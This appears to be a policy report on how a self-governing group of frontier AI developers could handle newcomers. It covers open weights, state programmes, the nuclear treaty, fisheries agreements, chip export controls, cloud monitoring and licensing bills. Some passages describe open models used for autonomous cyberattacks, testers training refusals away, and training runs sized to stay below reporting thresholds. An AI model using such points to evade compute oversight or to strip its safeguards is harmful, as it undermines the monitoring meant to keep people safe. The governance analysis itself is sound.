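A firm that runs Ergo unchanged has a model about a generation behind the best closed ones. But it has learned little about how to build the next one, and its capability stays the same until somebody publishes a better model.

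A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model may improve its performance. Airbnb has fine-tuned a model to summarise customer support cases, which makes the model better at that narrow task but brings Airbnb no closer to the frontier. More intensive training can bring much larger gains. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October, then raised its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score from 28 to 41 percent with three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Another company with the weights could try the same if it had the chips, the staff and a large stock of programming tasks. A company like Anysphere might reach the frontier in programming this way while remaining well behind in other subjects.

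A firm that wants to build a stronger general model saves the cost of pretraining. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, reports that Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total was:

4,000 chips × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, or $23 million at an illustrative $4 an hour. The newcomer also saves the two months, and it can distil from the model without an account that anyone could close. Under the European rule for modifiers, it would become a provider itself only after adding about 7 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. But it still has to pay for experiments, usually the larger expense, and it starts behind competitors that keep improving. If it succeeds, it becomes a frontier developer, but it will have needed most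 of what any other entrant needs, so outsiders could watch for the same hiring and chip purchases.

Open weights give many people near-frontier capability but make it only somewhat cheaper to become a frontier developer. A self-governing group that mainly worries about who trains the next and most powerful model can tolerate a good deal of openness. It has much more to fear if last year's models are already capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because every user is then a potential threat and the group can't identify them.

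### Evidence of misuse

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software, originally written to test a client's defences, that lets a model look for weaknesses and exploit them on its own. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing the low cost of these attacks largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to company-hosted models, so open weights can't account for all of the increase, and the NCSC doesn't say how much they account for.

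The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. So far, open models seem to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but not unstoppable. This is still serious for organisations that neglect basic security. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The NCSC also warned that attacks, which are now noisy and easy to detect, may become harder to detect if future tools are built for stealth.

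### The argument over openness

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI soon joined despite mostly selling closed models, but Anthropic did not sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories by early August.

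The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Open weights also put competitive pressure on leading developers, which the House chairmen's account of why American firms choose Chinese models supports. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings and experiment with its training without the developer's permission. With a closed model, they can usually test only what the developer chooses to offer.

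Open weights also protect customers from depending on a single supplier. Mowshowitz, who opposes open frontier models, mentions that the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily. Businesses that rented the model couldn't keep using it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running. A small group of developers that can exclude newcomers in the name of safety can also use that power to keep prices high or decide who gets advanced AI. Open weights limit that power because the group can't control who has the model, which is also why open weights weaken safety rules.

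The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When many people read a program's code, somebody may find a flaw. The maintainers then fix it, and users install the update. Researchers can find some problems in an AI model by testing it, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading its billions of parameters. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, an attacker will keep the old one.

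In a reply for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also wouldn't stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its own army. This also counts against part of the House chairmen's programme, because a ban in federal contracts can protect the government's own systems but doesn't apply to attackers.

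Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about who gains more from wide access. The signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses first. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. However, NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Amodei is more worried about biology, where a model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. Wide access could therefore be tolerable in cybersecurity but disastrous in biology, so a single verdict on open weights would be a mistake.

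Both sides have commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Microsoft rents out servers for running them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Next Web points out that the alleged distillation of Fable gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance.

Four days after the open-weights letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development. OpenAI signed the first letter, and its chief scientist signed the second. The letters are compatible if developers keep publishing models that are well behind the frontier, but harder to reconcile if the best open models are only months behind.

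### Testing and delaying releases

Amodei proposes requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempting weaker models. The developer would then publish or withhold the weights depending on the results.

Open models need stricter testing because users can remove their safeguards. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, compared with about 51 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those refusals help against casual misusers who run the model unmodified. To learn what a determined misuser could do, testers have to train the refusals away and then measure the abilities that remain. They also have to allow for better attack software that somebody may write a year later, because the publisher of an open model can't restrict access in response, as the developer of a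 closed model can.

Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare. Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks while developers, security specialists and government authorities tried the preview. Mistral kept improving the model during that time, so the testers used a weaker model than the one it published, unless they also received later versions. Three weeks is short compared with the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model. A longer delay could let software companies use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before equivalent open weights appear, though it would help less against biological threats, where preparation takes years.

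Holding back a model's weights helps defenders only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Amodei accepts that testing has the same problem and would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China is vulnerable to them too. Without an international agreement, an American law could keep Ergo's successor off Hugging Face, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights on a server in China.

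## State programmes that need no one's consent

State programmes, meaning AI development that a government runs, commissions or mainly pays for, are the newcomers that a self-governing group is least likely to be able to bind. Moonshot has to obey Chinese law, but a government building a frontier model writes the law itself, and no other government can simply order it to stop.

### What a government can do that a company can't

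A company needs customers, or investors who expect customers later, but a government can pay for a model out of taxes because its army or intelligence agencies want one. It can keep paying even if nobody would ever buy the model.

A state can also keep the work secret. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, yet most members of Congress didn't know what it was for. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and Soviet spies later supplied the details. Outsiders watching for a secret AI programme would see no fundraising or product launches, but they might notice chip purchases or researchers who had stopped publishing.

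Governments can exempt themselves from their own rules too, as New York and Illinois did in their frontier AI laws. The EU's exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exempts a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army, but not a ministry that uses AI to decide welfare claims. Part of the legal reason, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

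The word "exclusively" ought to keep the exclusion narrow, because most general-purpose models have many uses. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security, so the exclusion's limits are uncertain. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists a further exemption for research and development before a model's release. A defence ministry that trained a model and never released it could probably rely on either provision.

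A treaty could cover what national laws leave out, but only for the states that join it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without its consent. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on a duty only if the treaty's members intended this and the state "expressly accepts that obligation in writing" (United Nations, *Treaties and Third States*, 1980).

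The main exception is custom. If nearly all states follow a rule for years because they believe the law requires it, the rule can come to bind the remaining states too, though usually not those that objected from the start. No rule about training AI models is close to becoming custom. Treaties normally bind companies only through their own governments, so a state that stays out of an AI treaty also keeps its companies out.

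### State programmes in late 2026

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine AI with its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the programme at $5 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

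The individual projects are small beside a frontier developer's budget. In October the department chose 12 of them for second-phase awards totalling $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), or about $13 million each. By the estimate given earlier, the chip time for Mistral Large 4 alone might have cost $23 million. The projects apply AI to scientific problems and don't try to build the most capable general model. For frontier models the mission turns to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

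The laboratories could do more if the government told them to. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days, the total would be:

100,000 chips × 10^15 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than eight times the threshold in the American state laws. The Genesis Mission is not a frontier developer, but a machine like this would give the government the chips to become one.

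In 2023 the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Falcon was among the strongest open models of its day. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, so at least one American company could have known about the project before the release. Three years later, companies had made all four open-weight models in Amazon's comparison.

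Britain is putting public money into firms it hopes will become national champions, so far mostly in hardware. Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, describes a strategy built around a £1.1 billion hardware plan, with a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and support for chip start-ups. In November 2026 two public investors backed Fractile, a British designer of AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Neither the hardware plan nor the Fractile investment produces a frontier model, but domestic chips and a national supercomputer would make it harder for other countries to keep Britain out of frontier AI later.

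The quickest way for a government to get frontier capability is to buy it. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of them at or near the frontier. Britain is buying from much younger firms. Its £100 million scheme buys research from the country's own AI start-ups, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt launches Sovereign AI R&D Procurement competitions*. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners on 2 December.

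A self-governing group can accept government purchases more easily than the other arrangements, because the supplier still trains the model and, if it belongs to the group, is still bound by the group's rules on training. The group has much less say over what a government does with the model afterwards.

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that a government has itself trained a model near the frontier, though it can't rule out a secret one. A government that wanted to move quickly could also take over a company already at the frontier. If China pooled its compute in one project, a possibility Parrack considers, the new entrant would consist largely of existing developers under new control. A group that had recruited one of those developers might then have a member that took orders from a defence ministry.

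### A list closed by date: the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

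Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate towards disarmament.

A cut-off date avoids several problems with the definitions of a frontier developer. Nobody has to estimate anything, and the list of who qualifies doesn't change over time. The cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened, so no government could rush to test a bomb in order to qualify. A country also had to have exploded a bomb, not just built one, and other countries could usually detect an explosion from ground tremors or fallout.

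The treaty's cutoff date kept the group of recognised nuclear states from growing. India could join only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil and joined on the same terms. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread, because alliances with the superpowers and the cost of a bomb programme also discouraged many countries.

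The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop some of the states that most wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own tests within weeks of the 1998 ones. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but experts generally believe that it built its first around 1967, the treaty's cut-off for recognised nuclear-weapon states. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

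The treaty indirectly affects states that never signed it. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is open to inspection. This rule doesn't need the buyer's consent because the duty falls on the seller. Some proposed AI treaties would apply the same idea to chips.

A cut-off date could quickly settle the first members of an AI group, but the list would go out of date. Nuclear weapons from 1966 still matter, but a company that led in AI in 2026 may be far behind by 2029. The list would then include that company and leave out the new leader. The nuclear bargain also let countries give up bombs and keep reactors. A general-purpose model is much harder to divide in this way, since the same model may help one user design a medicine and another design a weapon. A country that gave up frontier AI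 would lose a good part of its economic future along with any military use.

### The new member problem in fisheries

Newcomers are a more routine problem in fishing. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Any state may send boats to the high seas beyond that line. Many fish stocks cross the line, so coastal states and distant fleets manage them together through regional organisations. In *Fish Wars on the High Seas*, McKelvey, Sandal and Steinshamn (2000) distinguish interlopers, who fish without joining, from new members, who are willing to join but must agree on terms with the existing members.

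Kaitala and Munro (1997), in *The conservation and management of high seas fishery resources*, showed that new members can wreck an agreement even if they obey every rule. FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks* explains the argument with four states, V, W, X and Y, that share an overfished stock. They make sacrifices for seven years so that the stock can recover. In the eighth year, when fishing is about to become profitable again, state Z asks to join. Z accepts the rules and wants the same share as everyone else, free of charge. It would profit from a recovery for which it gave up nothing, and if the four founders expect this, they may never start rebuilding the stock.

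A small example with invented numbers shows how the expectation does its damage. Suppose that each founder would earn $55 million in total if the four made no agreement and went on overfishing. Game theorists call this the threat point, the payoff that a player can fall back on without a deal. If the founders instead stop fishing for seven years, they earn nothing in that time, but the recovered stock is then worth $240 million, which all members share equally. All the figures are at today's value. With *m* newcomers, each member receives:

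240 / (4 + *m*)

| Newcomers | Each founder's payoff ($ million) | Gain or loss against no agreement | Each newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | +5 | – |
| 1 | 48 | −7 | 48 |
| 2 | 40 | −15 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | −25 | 30 |

The agreement is worth making if no newcomers arrive, but a single newcomer leaves every founder worse off than if they had carried on overfishing.

The mere possibility of a newcomer can be enough to break the agreement. If the founders think there is a probability *p* that one will arrive, each expects to earn 60 − 12*p* million dollars, which falls below the $55 million from overfishing once *p* exceeds 5/12, or about 42 percent. Founders who gain more from the agreement can accept more newcomers. If overfishing earned each of them only $35 million, the agreement would hold with two newcomers but not three.

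Founders could charge for entry. With one newcomer, they need at least $28 million in total to get back to $55 million each, which leaves the newcomer with at most $20 million of its $48 million. But if the newcomer can earn more than $20 million by staying outside and fishing anyway, no fee satisfies both sides. *Shared Fish Stocks and High Seas Issues* (Bjørndal and Munro, 2005) describes the same dilemma, in which giving newcomers full shares may cause the agreement to fail, but giving them smaller shares tempts them to ignore it.

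Australia and New Zealand had trouble with outside boats at the South Tasman Rise, an undersea ridge where boats catch orange roughy, a slow-growing fish that can live for 150 years. In late 1997 the two governments agreed on a limit of 2,100 tonnes for the following season, with no provision for anyone else. During the 1999–2000 season, three boats flagged to South Africa and one flagged to Belize arrived. They left under diplomatic pressure, but FAO cites anecdotal evidence that they may have caught 6,200 tonnes first. The Australian and New Zealand fleets took nearly 3,700 tonnes that season, well over their own informal limit. Two seasons later, the whole catch was under 190 tonnes. The newcomers probably made the damage much worse, but Australia and New Zealand had already failed to restrain their own fleets.

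### How the Fish Stocks Agreement responds

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, negotiated in 1995 and in effect since 2001, lets a state fish a managed stock only if it joins the regional organisation or agrees to apply its rules (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, 1995). Any state with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, and the terms may not discriminate against it.

But the Agreement doesn't promise newcomers an equal share. When members decide a newcomer's share, they must consider the condition of the stock, what each state has contributed to conservation and research, and the needs of coastal communities and of developing countries in the region. Members have read these criteria in their own favour. In 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization warned future members that its stocks were fully allocated, so they could expect little beyond new fisheries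 and a quota reserved for "Others".

This protects the founders' investment but disadvantages countries that are only now building fleets. These countries have no record of past catches on which to base a claim to quota, and they might not be able to afford it if members sold it. FAO found no obvious solution to this problem.

The Agreement also helps members find out who is fishing. States have to license and mark their boats and make them report their positions, by satellite where appropriate. In an area that a regional organisation manages, its members' inspectors may board boats from any state that has accepted the Agreement, even one that hasn't joined the organisation. If the inspectors report a violation, the boat's own government normally has three working days to respond.

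A country that has not accepted the Agreement can argue, under the Vienna Convention rule, that none of this applies to it. FAO explains that fishing by that country's boats on the high seas is then "unregulated" rather than illegal, and members are less sure what they may do about it. One option is to refuse imports of fish without a certificate showing that the catch was acceptable. Like the nuclear export rule, this puts pressure on outsiders through their trading partners.

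Governments sometimes limit their catch even when newcomers are likely. In 2005 Bjørndal and Munro warned that Atlantic bluefin tuna could collapse within a few years. They also warned that any recovery would attract many potential entrants, because a single fish could sell for as much as $100,000. Governments cut the quotas sharply around 2010 and the stock recovered.

AI developers that slow down voluntarily are in much the same position as V, W, X and Y. They pay for testing and give up sales now in the hope of a safer industry later, and a newcomer that joins later can take some of their customers. If they expect this, they have less reason to slow down. The comparison is weaker for state programmes, because a bargain over shares assumes that the newcomer wants income, and no share of the market will satisfy a government that wants a model for its army. Overfishing takes months or years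 to do its damage, which gives members some time to react, whereas one reckless AI release could cause a disaster before the other developers had identified the newcomer.

### Bombs, boats and training runs

Both precedents depend on being able to see what others are doing. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh a country's stock and compare it with the records. A fishing boat is visible, sails under a country's flag and usually lands its catch at a port. Neither kind of monitoring is perfect. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under nuclear inspection, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. A fishing captain can switch off the transponder or register the boat in another country.

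A training run is harder to observe than either, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. A government can also use a finished model for years without any public event comparable to a nuclear test.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the supply chain for AI chips is easier to monitor than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state can't rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium because both need a scarce input and a large, conspicuous facility.

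This is a good argument about who has chips, but it doesn't establish what they do with them. Belfield also accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the hardware that a frontier model needs. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests this has begun. At the speed assumed for Solstice, about 12,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. A government could do a training run of that size on an eighth of a machine like Solstice while scientists used the rest for fusion research, and outsiders who knew the location of every chip would see nothing unusual.

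## Keeping newcomers out: chips, cloud services and licences

A government that knows where a chip is may not know what the chip is being used to train, but it can still block chip sales. A newcomer has to buy or rent chips, and it may later have to register or ask permission to train or release a model. At nearly all of these points a government or a supplier can refuse, but the developers who would like to keep the newcomer out mostly cannot.

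### Selling chips

Governments can control advanced AI chips more easily than most things a developer needs, because few firms make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and in the worst case halt production.

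The United States has so far relied on export controls. Rules that the Commerce Department issued in October 2022 and tightened a year later require a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China and some other countries. The main test is a chip's total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The later H100 and H200 both score about 15,800. At first the department refused licences for such chips to China by default. In January 2026 it began to decide case by case on chips scoring below 21,000. These include the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000.

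A licence application tells the department who wants chips, how many and where, but gives it no information about a domestic newcomer, such as Amazon, or a company that bought its chips before the rules came in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, whether a middleman has passed it on, and whether a restricted company is renting an equivalent one. The controls themselves provide no way to check any of this.

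### The Nvidia hearings

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December he told the Senate he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

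Most other points remained in dispute. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang denied knowing of any diversion through Megaspeed, and that one congressman called this "very willful blindness". Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, and later accused him of lying to Congress.

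Public records aren't enough to determine how many chips smugglers have moved. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Most of these are probably legitimate, but on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for.

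A small number of smuggled chips can matter to a fast follower, even though it would hardly change the balance of compute between the US and China. By the estimate given earlier, the final training run for DeepSeek's R1 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips could supply in two months.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield, who compares training a model to enriching uranium, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that joined a safety regime could buy advanced chips, and sellers would have a duty to refuse exports to all others, as with nuclear exports.

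Such an agreement could serve all three purposes of a boundary by identifying buyers, excluding countries that stayed out and binding those that joined. American export licences do little to bind buyers, because they depend mainly on where a chip is going and who will use it. A Chinese company that gets a licence for H200s does not have to promise to test its models for dangerous abilities.

The bargain would work only while outsiders needed the sellers. China makes its own AI chips, which are worse than Nvidia's but make a refusal to sell less harmful. A country with a large stock of chips could also delay joining for several years. The sellers would have to reach an agreement and keep to it, but the US government banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

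### Renting chips

A newcomer that can't buy chips can rent them, and the cloud company then learns more than an export official would. Its billing records already show who the customer is, which chips they use and for how long. It can often also tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

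President Biden's 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order. Officials have also proposed extending export controls to cloud services, because a company that rents a chip in another country gets much the same benefit as one that imports it.

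A lighter check, which Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim, would have each cloud company add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at some fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws works out as:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

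A warning at one-tenth of the threshold would come after 6.9 million chip-hours. That is too much to rent by accident, so the warning would give good notice of a new entrant relying on sheer scale. But it would have missed a run the size of R1's, which took 2.8 million chip-hours.

Each cloud company sees only its own customers, and none sees a developer that owns its own data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, also build models. If they decided which newcomers could rent chips, they would be choosing their own competitors. A legal duty to check identities, with the government deciding whom to refuse, would reduce this conflict of interest, but each company would still see only its own customers.

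### Registering large clusters

The 2023 order also required organisations to report very large clusters of chips, including their location and computing power. It applied to clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip can in theory perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

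That threshold was too high to catch many newcomers. With 20,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days without having to report the cluster. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s, with a combined capacity of roughly 3 percent of the threshold. The order had a separate reporting rule for models, but officials would have depended on the developer to disclose the training run.

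A lower threshold would cover more clusters, most of them unrelated to frontier AI. Even so, a register of clusters could give officials months of notice, because an owner usually has to find a site, electricity and chips before any training starts. The register would not show who was going to use the cluster, and the owner might be a landlord that had not yet found a tenant.

### Registering developers and models

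Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that a government needs to know who is building advanced AI before it can decide what to do about it. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly propose that developers register their largest models and confidentially tell the government how they trained them and what the models can do.

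The argument for a registry starts from how ordinary registration is. Companies have to register before they trade, and owners have to register their cars before driving them on the road. Courts, tax offices and police could hardly work without these records, even though registration doesn't make companies honest or drivers careful. Officials dealing with AI have mostly had to rely on whatever developers chose to publish. A registry would give them basic information without anyone first having to settle how dangerous the models are, and developers would not have to wait for approval.

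Registration could also help officials deal with an unexpected newcomer. An unregistered developer would be breaking the law whether or not its model had harmed anyone, so officials could act before they fully understood the model. The requirement would be stronger if cloud companies and large customers had to check the register before doing business with a developer.

A registry of this kind would mainly inform the government. If the filings were confidential, other developers would still not know who was about to join them. It would also work best on newcomers that gave little cause for worry, such as companies with lawyers and American customers, because a secret foreign project would not register. The New York and Illinois registers described earlier will also miss small firms.

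### Permission to train

American developers don't generally need permission to start a training run, but Florida wants to impose something like a permission requirement on OpenAI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's attempt to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Even if Florida succeeds, an order against OpenAI would not apply to a newcomer.

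The case for requiring approval before training is that a model can do harm before its release. Somebody may steal it, or the developer may use it internally to build a more capable one. But officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. They could judge only the developer's plans and past conduct, and a new entrant has no past conduct. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval before training.

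Such permission could be enforced through the chip itself. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small security circuits each count down an allowance of computation, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops working unless its owner obtains a new licence. 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent.

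There is enough space on the chip for metering, but Ansari notes that the technology still lacks working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips would have it. A newcomer with older chips could still operate without metering. The delay matters because the scheme depends on a few firms continuing to dominate chip production.

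### Permission to release

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in model releases without a general licensing law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The government also used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily. In September the leading companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

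Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the reviews are less voluntary than they sound. After what happened to Fable 5, developers have good reason to delay a release until officials are satisfied. This arrangement may be harder on a newcomer than a formal licence, since a licensing law would normally set out the standard and allow an appeal.

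A release rule can work only once a model exists, but officials can then test the model instead of guessing from its training compute. The rule does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally unless it explicitly covers internal use, and it cannot keep out open weights from abroad.

### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would put stronger powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December). The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

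| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Frontier developers, in tiers in the July version | The most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
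| Internal use | July version allowed orders to suspend development | Approval applies to release | Testing before internal use as well |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have excluded a well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell. The July FRONTIER Act sorted developers into three tiers based on revenue, spending and a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

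A threshold based on spending can cover start-ups that have no revenue. The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, which would include the cost of improving somebody else's model. But if every tier also requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover a company that distilled an excellent model with 3 × 10^24, however much it spent.

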